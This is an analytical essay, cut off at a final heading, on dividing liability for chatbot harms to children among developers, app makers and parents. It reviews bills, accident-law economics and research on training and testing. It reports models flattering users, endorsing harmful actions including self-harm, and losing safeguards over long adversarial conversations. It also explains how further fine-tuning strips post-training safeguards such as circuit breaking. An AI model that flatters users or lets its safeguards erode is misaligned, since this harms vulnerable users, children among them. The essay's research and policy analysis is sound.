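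General-purpose chatbots are a hard case. NYU CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* points out that chatbots give children new ways to reach sexual content, and that companies' guardrails against it have sometimes failed. But a chatbot writes its replies on request, so it has no fixed set of pages that a court could check against a one-third threshold for sexual content. *Paxton* also gives little support to rules on flattery or diet advice, which are not sexual material. Both cases concerned websites, so neither decided how far the First Amendment protects model-generated text.

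### When parental controls are compulsory

The law can also require parental choice. Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz introduced the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) with two colleagues in April. The bill would cover publicly available services whose main function is an open-ended chatbot. It exempts customer-service bots and educational products, so it probably would not cover the homework app. It probably would not cover a developer that only rents its model to other companies, either. The original text sets different rules by age for the services it covers.

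| | Under 13 | 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The child needs a family account | A parent must consent; a family account is optional |
| Time limits, rewards, notifications and similar settings | Most protective by default; the parent can change them | Most protective by default; the parent can change them only through a family account |
| Conversations | The parent can read a full record | The parent can read a full record only with a family account |

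A family account would also include tools for analyzing a child's conversations "at scale" and alerts when the child tries to get around the controls. The bill does not define the most protective time limit, so a literal reading could set it at zero.

Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, sets out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The EFF argues that the bill would prescribe one way for families to supervise teenagers and would treat a 17-year-old much like a small child. No federal law makes a 17-year-old get a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google. The EFF also warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers and civil litigants, and that a relative might get hold of them in a family dispute. The bill bars companies from using data they collect for compliance for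 any other purpose, or keeping it longer than necessary. These limits would curb commercial use, but they would not protect a teenager from someone who got into the parent's account.

The bill states that it does not require age verification, but it applies whenever a company knows, or a reasonable person would have known, that a user is a minor. Mullin expects companies to start checking ages to avoid liability. That prediction is plausible, since a company that wrongly treated a child as an adult could face a federal or state lawsuit. EFF would rather regulators enforce existing laws on children's privacy and deceptive products, and let parents who want family accounts choose services that offer them.

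ITIF praises the bill's emphasis on parents but calls the bill "flawed". It also worries about the conversation records, particularly for older teenagers and children whose parents do not have their best interests in mind. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill would fix one product design in law and displace outcome-based safety standards, such as the duty of care that ITIF finds too vague. A company can follow a list of required features more easily than a duty of care, but the list will go out of date sooner.

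Public Knowledge objects for a different reason to the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. It says companies could comply by keeping children out, without making the product safer for anyone else. The group preferred Character.AI's earlier approach, which was to give under-18s a separate, more restrictive model, before the company closed open-ended chats to them in November 2025. A separate model is a change at the model layer, so opponents of age restrictions can end up supporting safety by design.

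The CHATBOT Act also has support from groups that usually disagree. In *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, the America First Policy Institute asks Congress to require regular safety disclosures from companies and custodial accounts, which let parents monitor and control a child's AI use. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, both the institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also wants duties on developers, back the bill.

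The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August 2026. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that this version would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify their parents if there was a family account. The amendments thus added duties about the chatbot's own behavior to a bill meant to put parents in charge. The House had already passed its own package, the KIDS Act. On 9 October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not yet agreed on the competing online-safety bills.

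### What parental choice leaves out

Matthew Raine, whose son Adam's death led to the lawsuit against OpenAI, has told lawmakers that parental controls are "the very, very minimum". Andrews reports in *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* that Raine did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way one had talked to his son. Parental controls do not protect a 20-year-old, or a 15-year-old whose parents never switch them on. *Online Safety Controls*, a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, describes existing tools as underused, difficult to navigate and often ineffective.

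Families may also disagree less than Cato's examples suggest. They differ about religion and sexuality, but hardly any parent wants a chatbot to encourage suicide. Letting each family choose adds little in such cases, and a safer model would protect children whose parents are not paying attention.

Cato and ITIF can answer that the agreement ends when someone has to write the rule. Almost everyone would support a ban on encouraging self-harm, but companies that fear lawsuits could block all discussion of self-harm. ITIF would leave adults like the 20-year-old free to choose an affirming chatbot, though a vulnerable adult may not be choosing freely.

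The problem of unused controls is harder to answer. ITIF rejects warning labels because most people ignore them, and a control that parents ignore has the same weakness. The child flag would reduce parents' work to one setting per device, but they would still have to turn it on.

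## The case for dividing the duty according to control

The third view is that each party should answer for what it can know and change. In the homework app, the developer would answer for how the model generally handles questions about food and weight, and the app maker would answer for its own instructions, filters and alerts. Parents could still help, but the companies' duties would not depend on whether they did.

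*Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, compares a shared duty to car safety, in which governments require seat belts, manufacturers install them, and parents and teachers show children how to use them. Like the comparisons with toys and airbags, this analogy doesn't show how to split a duty between two companies, but the economics of accident law offers a way to do so.

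### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when any one of several parties could have prevented an accident, the party that could have done so at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey for the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, explain the reasoning. If the parties could bargain beforehand at no cost, they would leave prevention to whoever could do it most cheaply. Real bargaining costs far too much, and a 14-year-old cannot negotiate with the developer of a model she has never heard of. A court should therefore place the loss on the party that would have taken on prevention under such a bargain.

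For some chatbot harms, the cheapest cost avoider is clear. If one line in the system prompt would stop a biology tutor from setting pupils calorie targets, the app maker can add it in minutes, while retraining the model would cost far more. If the model flatters users in every app, the developer can probably fix it more cheaply. The cheapest cost avoider can therefore differ between harms within the same chatbot, so a law that made one party responsible for all of them would sometimes choose the wrong party.

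However, the rule assumes that one party's precaution removes the whole risk. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, warns that it can mislead when both parties ought to take some care, as drivers and cyclists usually should. In one of his examples, an accident that costs 100 has a 15% chance of happening if neither side takes care, so the expected cost is 15. Care by the victim alone costs 2 and lowers the chance to 12%, for a total expected cost of 14. Care by the injurer alone costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. Care by both costs 5 and lowers the chance to 6%, for a total of 11. A court that placed the duty on whichever party could reduce the total more would choose the injurer, and the total would be 13 instead of 11.

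### When both companies should act

The same calculation applies to two companies whose product may harm a child. In this invented example, expected harm (the chance of harm multiplied by its size) is 100 if neither company takes care, and taking care costs each company 10. The table compares a case where the two layers mostly catch different failures with one where they mostly catch the same ones.

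| Who takes care | Cost of care | Harm, different failures | Total cost | Harm, same failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deployer only | 10 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Developer only | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 20 | 15 | **35** | 35 | 55 |

If the layers catch different failures, both companies should act, because the total falls to 35. If they catch the same failures, the total is 55, compared with 50 when only the developer takes care, because the deployer spends 10 to reduce harm by only 5.

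The break-even point is a combined harm of 30. If the layers failed independently of each other, the combined harm would be 20, because the developer lets through 40% of the harm and the deployer lets through half of that. The deployer should therefore act unless common mode failure makes its safeguards fail in the same conversations as the model.

The sum also gives a unit of harm to a child the same weight as a unit of company spending, which many people would reject. If harm had more than twice the weight of spending, both companies should act even when their layers overlap. A legislature therefore needs a technical estimate of the overlap and a moral judgment about how much to spend on reducing the remaining harm.

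The best division may also change as models improve. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI recommendation and can pay to check whether it is false. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the professional cannot observe how much. Holding the professional liable encourages checking, while holding the developer liable encourages accuracy. The paper finds that the professional should be liable only when checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough for checking to matter less.

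In their model, the developer may also make the system less accurate if people get better at checking. A deployer's improved filter might have a similar effect on a model supplier. However, a homework app differs from the doctor's office because no adult reads each reply before the pupil does.

### Giving both companies a reason to act

Even when both companies should take care, the way a court divides losses may discourage one of them from doing so. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that fixed shares weaken incentives, because a party that prevents harm saves only its own share of the loss. In the example with different failures, the deployer can reduce harm from 40 to 15 by spending 10 on care. If it always paid 30% of losses, it would save only 7.5, so it would not take care. Its share would have to be at least 40% to justify the spending.

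A negligence rule, by contrast, makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law requires. If the developer has done its part and the deployer has not, the deployer is liable for the whole remaining harm of 40, so it is better off spending 10 to do its part. The developer has the same kind of incentive, so in theory both act.

In practice, a court has to know what proper care is for each company, and Shavell points out that this usually depends on what the other can do. Courts also tend to ignore precautions they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how carefully its raters handled conversations about dieting. A negligence rule could therefore push companies towards visible measures, such as filters and parental controls, and away from better training.

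A negligence rule has two other drawbacks. When both companies have taken proper care, the family bears the remaining harm of 15. And since the companies owe nothing for that harm, they have no reason to consider it when deciding how many teenagers to recruit. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, deals with both problems. But if each company pays a fixed share, their incentives are weak again.

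### Linking the two safety arguments

Neither company can choose sensible precautions without knowing what the other has done. In industries such as aerospace, companies write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. McDermid and colleagues propose dividing the safety case for an AI system into modules. The developer's module would cover the general model, drawing on its tests and guardrails. The deployer's module would cover the finished system, the hazards of its setting, and the controls against them. If someone has adapted the model for a narrower purpose, another module would cover the adaptation.

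To join the modules, the developer would describe general ways its model goes wrong, and the deployer would work out how each could cause harm in its own product. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting a method from process engineering, which involves asking what happens if something is missing, appears when it shouldn't, is excessive or is the wrong thing. In the homework app, the model might leave out a crisis line, give a calorie target nobody requested or give a pupil advice meant for an adult. If the developer warned that its model loses track of a user's age in long chats, the app maker could repeat the age in its instructions or shorten the chats.

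Nobody has yet made this link work for general-purpose models, and McDermid and colleagues call it a research problem. Engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, which is too slow for models that change every few months. But it is also hard for a developer to analyse its model in isolation. A chatbot model has far more possible uses than an electric car's motor, and McDermid and colleagues report that even the motor is difficult to assess without knowing whether the car has one on the rear axle or one at each wheel.

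The proposal would divide regulators' work in a similar way. A national AI regulator would study general models and advise sector regulators, who would assess specific uses and report wider problems back to it.

Goemans and colleagues focus instead on companies whose additions make a model significantly more capable. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies building the most capable systems could run their own evaluations and add their own safeguards.

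They would not extend this to everyone, because holding a language-learning app to the standards of a leading AI laboratory may not be feasible or useful. For child safety, a better trigger for duties than capability would be a design choice that raises the risk to children, such as marketing to teenagers or giving the chatbot a romantic persona. Goemans and colleagues also accept that the underlying model limits what any system can do, and they want duties on systems to supplement those on models.

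In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that a system is not safe just because its developer has trained good judgment into the model, the system's most visible part. The model can judge only from what reaches it in the conversation, and it cannot establish for itself what the deployer intends, who is typing, or what other software will do with the reply. Singhal concludes that safeguards in the model are necessary but not sufficient, and that people and institutions should answer for failures according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

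This argument fits the nurse and the teenager who type the same question about painkillers. But Singhal writes mainly about catastrophic risks and leaves open how effective model safeguards are. The argument shows that some risk can remain outside the model, but not how much. If a well-trained model handled nearly all the teenager's questions safely, the deployer would still have a duty but less risk to manage.

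### When each company blames the other

When companies share a duty, each can blame the other. If the homework app recommends a starvation diet, the app maker can say that the model should have refused. The developer can reply that nobody told the model the user was 14. Singhal calls this the "problem of many hands", a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on computing. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible.

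The prospect of sharing blame can also weaken precautions before any harm occurs. *Least Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2004) considers parties who don't know each other's costs and so can't predict which of them a court will treat as the cheapest cost avoider. Each party's precautions reduce the chance of liability for both, so each is tempted to rely on the other, and both spend too little on precautions. The paper finds that regulation removes this problem.

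A law could, for example, require the developer to test the model for dangerous diet advice using simulated teenage users, and require the app maker to tell the model users' ages and test the finished app. Neither could then skip its own task by pointing to the other's. The list of required tasks would have to be short, because nobody can write down every precaution in advance. A broader duty of care could cover the rest.

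When harm occurs anyway, a court has to divide the liability. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, proposes dividing it by how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident. A company would then gain from each risk it reduced, even if the court could not say exactly how much care the law required. Colorado has chosen to divide liability by fault for some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI. Both approaches need evidence about what would have happened if one company had behaved differently. For a chatbot, that could mean replaying the conversation with a different filter or model version, so companies would have to keep the old versions and enough records to do this.

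Under joint liability, the family can collect all its damages from either company without waiting for the answer, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. This matters most when the deployer is a small firm with no money, because the developer has to cover the shortfall. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier research by Hay and Spier that supports making manufacturers pay the damages that users of their products cannot.

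The drawback is that a developer could have to pay for the carelessness of an app maker it knew little about. It might respond by checking its customers more closely, which would help children. It might also refuse to serve small customers, to the benefit of its largest ones. One compromise makes a defendant liable for the full amount only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. But if a bankrupt app maker bore 55%, the developer would owe only its own share, and the family would again lose most of its compensation.

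### Contracts and missing information

Companies can use contracts to change how the law divides responsibility between them, as OpenAI does in its terms for business customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a contract divides losses between the two companies but gives nothing to the person harmed. If several parties could reduce a risk, a rule that holds only some of them liable encourages the others to invest too little in reducing it.

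Supporters of free contracting could answer that customers will avoid unsafe suppliers, but this depends on whether customers can judge the risk. Schäfer and Schönenberger find that when buyers know the risks perfectly, companies take proper care even with no liability, because a dangerous product loses sales. When buyers cannot judge the risk, a company gains nothing by making its product safer. A bank might have staff who can test a rented model for weeks, but a five-person homework company probably doesn't.

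*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models how one supplier and several competing deployers invest in safety. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers make their own safety investments and compete for customers. The model assumes that only the deployers bear the losses from accidents. Competition generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the supplier may spend too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit. A legal minimum for either side raises safety investment, although a strict one can slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

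These results favour a duty on developers even when deployers already have strong incentives. However, Tsoy assumes that both sides pay for more safety training, so one side's spending partly replaces the other's. A filter that catches what training misses would not replace training in the same way. Tsoy also assumes that deployers suffer reputational losses or penalties after an accident, but they may suffer neither if a teenager never reports a harmful conversation.

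One remedy is a duty that no contract can waive. According to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, the proposed AI LEAD Act would stop companies from using contracts to waive or limit their liability. A supplier could no longer cap what it owed at the customer's subscription fees. It could still raise those fees, and Tsoy finds that making the supplier liable leads to a similar outcome because the supplier may pass the cost on this way. Small deployers would pay for some of the protection, but they could budget for a higher fee more easily than for a lawsuit.

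Contracts can also move liability towards the developer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material its AI software had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise may attract customers and commit the company to avoiding infringement, because it would have to pay for any failure. A developer could make a similar promise about harm to children, and the law could require one when the customer is too small to assess the model.

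That still leaves the deployer choosing precautions without seeing how the developer trained the model. Goemans and colleagues want developers to explain the purpose and limits of their evaluations as well as the results. For the homework app, the most useful facts would be whether the tests included long conversations with simulated teenagers, which failures remained and what changed in the latest version. Deployers would also need to report dangerous replies in their apps to the developer, who may not otherwise learn of them.

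A developer could use disclosure to shift blame by publishing a long list of known faults and then arguing that any app maker who used the model had accepted them. A small firm might not understand the list, and even if it did, it might be unable to correct the faults. The law could prevent this by treating a warning as an addition to the developer's other duties. The developer would still have to fix a disclosed fault when retraining was the cheapest way to reduce the harm.

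Singhal suggests a stronger incentive to disclose. Developers who registered their training practices with a public authority would be judged against a recognised standard, while those who kept them secret would have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. This would help a family that cannot inspect the model, but a developer might struggle to disprove a claim if the deployer held the only record of the chat.

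Tying duties to control also gives companies an incentive to give up control. A developer could release a model's weights and say it can no longer stop misuse, or an app maker could rent a cheap model with no safety settings and say it had nothing to adjust. Both companies had control when they made those decisions. A workable rule would judge them on what they could have known and changed then, and on what they could still do when the harm occurred.

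## What data selection, training and pre-release testing can and cannot fix

Data selection can keep specific facts out of a model, but it does less to prevent tendencies such as flattery. Post-training can reduce flattery or make it worse, and pre-release tests can miss it.

### Keeping dangerous facts out of a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would lack knowledge related to biological weapons if its training data left the subject out, and whether it would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to add it.

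The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for them. Documents containing at least two of the terms could go on to a classifier, a small model trained to separate threat-related text from ordinary biology. Fewer than 10% of documents needed this second check, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For the main phase of training, the team was stricter and removed every document the word search caught, about 8% of the total.

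They then trained several models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small for a chatbot. For comparison, they gave some of the models trained on unfiltered data a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Filtering also lowered scores on multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered them further. Both safeguards had at most a minor effect on general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

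The difference was larger when the team tampered with the models by training them further on threat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, so a company could remove it by accident while adapting a model to its own product.

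| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on threat-related text | Largely holds for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Further training on ordinary text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| User supplies a passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Further training, then a passage containing the answer | Fails | Fails |

The third test matters for any chatbot that can search the web or read a document. Filtering removes a fact from the model's weights, but the model can still use the fact if it appears in the conversation. With biological weapons this may add little danger, since a person who can find the right page could read it without a chatbot. But if a teenager pastes in a starvation diet and asks for help sticking to it, she already has the diet, and the harm would come from the chatbot's encouragement.

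O'Brien and colleagues add that a company serving its own model could use this weakness by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a database that only trusted users can reach. A hospital app might then give a nurse information about overdoses that the same model would not have in a homework app. This would be hard to do for common painkillers, because a filter would have to remove much ordinary medical writing from the training data.

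Resistance to 10,000 training steps is also weaker protection than it sounds, because someone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the threat-related documents and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. The paper's own experiments used models that process protein sequences instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses, but further training costing at most about $80 restored the lost performance, even in the largest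 model.

Filtering training data gives the most lasting protection when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere. Text about crash diets or self-harm is easy to find, so a companion-app company could retrain a downloadable model on it with little trouble.

### Why removing bad text does less about bad behaviour

Filtering training data worked for O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions but has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect this is because dangerous biology requires precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as the instructions for modifying a particular virus, which a model has to reproduce exactly to be dangerous. A model can pick up a behavior like flattery from countless ordinary exchanges, without any precise knowledge.

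*Safety Pretraining* (2025) filtered harmful text out of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It also rewrote some of the text with explanations of the harm, to keep useful history and science. Researchers who tested the filtered models found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour could also get past their safeguards.

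Removing too much toxic text from training data can backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models trained on different amounts of toxic text. Without later correction, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output. But using prompts or adjusting the model's internal activity to reduce toxicity worked better on models whose training data was 10% toxic than on models trained on clean data. One explanation is that later training can suppress a behaviour more precisely if the model already distinguishes it clearly from others.

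Adding good examples to the training data looks more promising than removing text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios with a safe and an unsafe option, covering problems such as deception, power-seeking and flattery. A model trained on ordinary data chose the unsafe option 45% of the time. Removing most writing about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, which made up only about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%.

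The difference persisted after post-training. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the unsafe option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. After post-training, a model given extra examples of AI systems behaving badly was also safer than the ordinary one, which fits the idea that exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct. The good examples lowered average scores on general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from adding them in the last 10% of pretraining, so a developer would not have to start from scratch.

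Tice and colleagues' scenarios mostly concern an AI system's honesty and obedience to the people in charge of it. It is an open question whether invented conversations with troubled teenagers would work as well. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) takes a related approach, inserting safety comments into the pretraining text at regular intervals on the grounds that safe data alone is not enough.

A developer's filters may be much simpler than those in the research. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from its pretraining text, but left filters for specific harms to future work. It relied on post-training for the rest, using a separate model trained for safety as one of the final model's two teachers.

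A rule that judged developers by how much harmful text they removed from the training data would miss part of the problem and might make some models harder to correct. For flattery or diet advice, a better measure is how the finished model behaves.

### How human feedback can reward agreement

In the usual form of feedback training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

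*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement with users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward score and *β* is how strongly training favours high-reward replies. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

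Suppose a pupil tells the homework app that starving speeds up the metabolism, which is false. Before feedback training, the model agrees with her in 30% of its replies and corrects her in the rest. With *β* set to 1, the share that agree rises to 54% if agreeing replies score one point higher than correcting ones, and falls to 14% if they score one point lower. The same method can therefore make flattery worse or better, depending on what the raters prefer. It also adds less flattery if the model rarely agreed before training. If agreeing replies score one point higher, a starting share of 1% rises only to about 3%.

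Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score replies that agree with a user's mistake higher than replies that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on questions where correction scored higher.

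Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size would stop training from increasing such agreement while changing the model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. Applying the penalty would also require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by omission.

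### Where flattery begins

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the state attorneys general both attribute chatbots' flattery to training on human feedback, but newer measurements suggest that much of it is present before that training begins.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, a model learns to imitate example conversations chosen by the developer. Preference training follows, in which the model learns from people's choices between replies. The table averages the three models' scores, in per cent, on three tests. Higher scores mean more flattery.

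| What the model does | After pretraining | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

The largest increase was in advice, and it came with training on example conversations. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after a still later stage, which rewards answers a computer can check.

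The word "sycophancy" also covers behaviours that seem to have different causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families. When a question came with somebody's suggested answer, even models that had only been pretrained favoured that answer, more so if the suggestion came from a professor. Those models mostly kept their answers when a user simply replied that the answers seemed wrong, whereas all the post-trained versions changed their answers more often.

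This appears to contradict the first row of the table, in which models gave up correct answers most often straight after pretraining, but the two studies used different challenges. Later challenges in Yang and colleagues' series included reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues' basic objection gave no reason. A model may change its answer when given an argument, even a bad one, but not when the user merely expresses displeasure.

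Both groups studied models with no more than 8 billion weights. Leading commercial models are much larger and go through more kinds of feedback training, so human feedback could still be a cause of flattery in a product like ChatGPT. But the results weaken the defence that a model flatters people only because users like it, since developers choose the example conversations as well as the rewards. They also suggest that special training for the people who rate replies, one of the changes the attorneys general demanded, would leave much of the problem unsolved.

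### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that the committee cites, measured how often models flatter users and how the flattery affects them. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. When users described harmful actions, including deception and self-harm, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action.

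In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot took the side of half the participants. Compared with the rest, they rated themselves 25% more "in the right", were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, and rated their likelihood of returning for similar advice 13% higher. The effects on people's judgments were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply.

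Those experiments also tested two changes that a deployer could easily make. Using a neutral tone instead of a warm one did not significantly change people's judgments of the quarrel. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person made them trust it less, but it did not significantly change their judgments either. Labelling a flattering answer as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to undo its effect.

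The participants were Americans with an average age of 38, so the results may not hold for teenagers. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the measured gap may come from the disapproving replies making people more self-critical. The experiments mainly recorded people's stated intentions immediately after one conversation, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

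### When warning signs build up slowly

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Later experiments found similar problems in other companies' models and helped separate the possible causes.

For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), Peart, Hafner and Rocher worked with three mental health support workers to write nine conversations. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. No single sign was meant to amount to a crisis. Each conversation has two versions, one with all five signs in the user's 21st message and one with the signs spread over the conversation. The support workers decided what a good response would be, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside.

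| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The weaker models responded to the signs much less often when they had to connect remarks made many messages apart. Both versions were equally long, so length alone can't explain the drop. A pupil using the homework app could similarly mention over an evening that she skipped lunch, feels cold and has stopped seeing friends, with biology questions in between.

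The two Claude models come from the same developer, and their better results suggest that developers can reduce the problem, although it is unclear from the experiment which part of the models' training helped. Claude Opus 5 performed best but still fell short in 13% of conversations with scattered signs.

Persistent users present another difficulty. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three downloadable models by having a second copy of each play a user who kept pressing a harmful request. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% after about 50 exchanges. They suggest that concessions accumulate. The model processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, so one partly unsafe answer may make another more likely.

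The decline is not inevitable. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that, in 810 simulated conversations, worrying replies generally became more common as the conversations continued, but some conversations stayed safe throughout and others got worse and then recovered. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports no statistically significant drop in an added safety system's performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. That is encouraging, but 18 turns is short for someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

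### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release tests in unusual detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

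The new version did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, but a chatbot can also flatter users who have no malicious intent.

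Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't specifically identify flattery, and several were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions. Its release process had no test for flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company was researching emotional reliance.

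The A/B test was especially poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured clicks, preferences between replies and how much people used the product. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return, so a more flattering model would probably do better on such a test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

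OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The first remedy was one that a deployer could use, but OpenAI still replaced the model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure mattered.

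OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These measures should catch a repeat of the same fault. Catching faults that nobody has yet thought to measure depends more on judgment, and in April 2025 the company overruled a warning that turned out to be right.

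### What a test can establish about months of use

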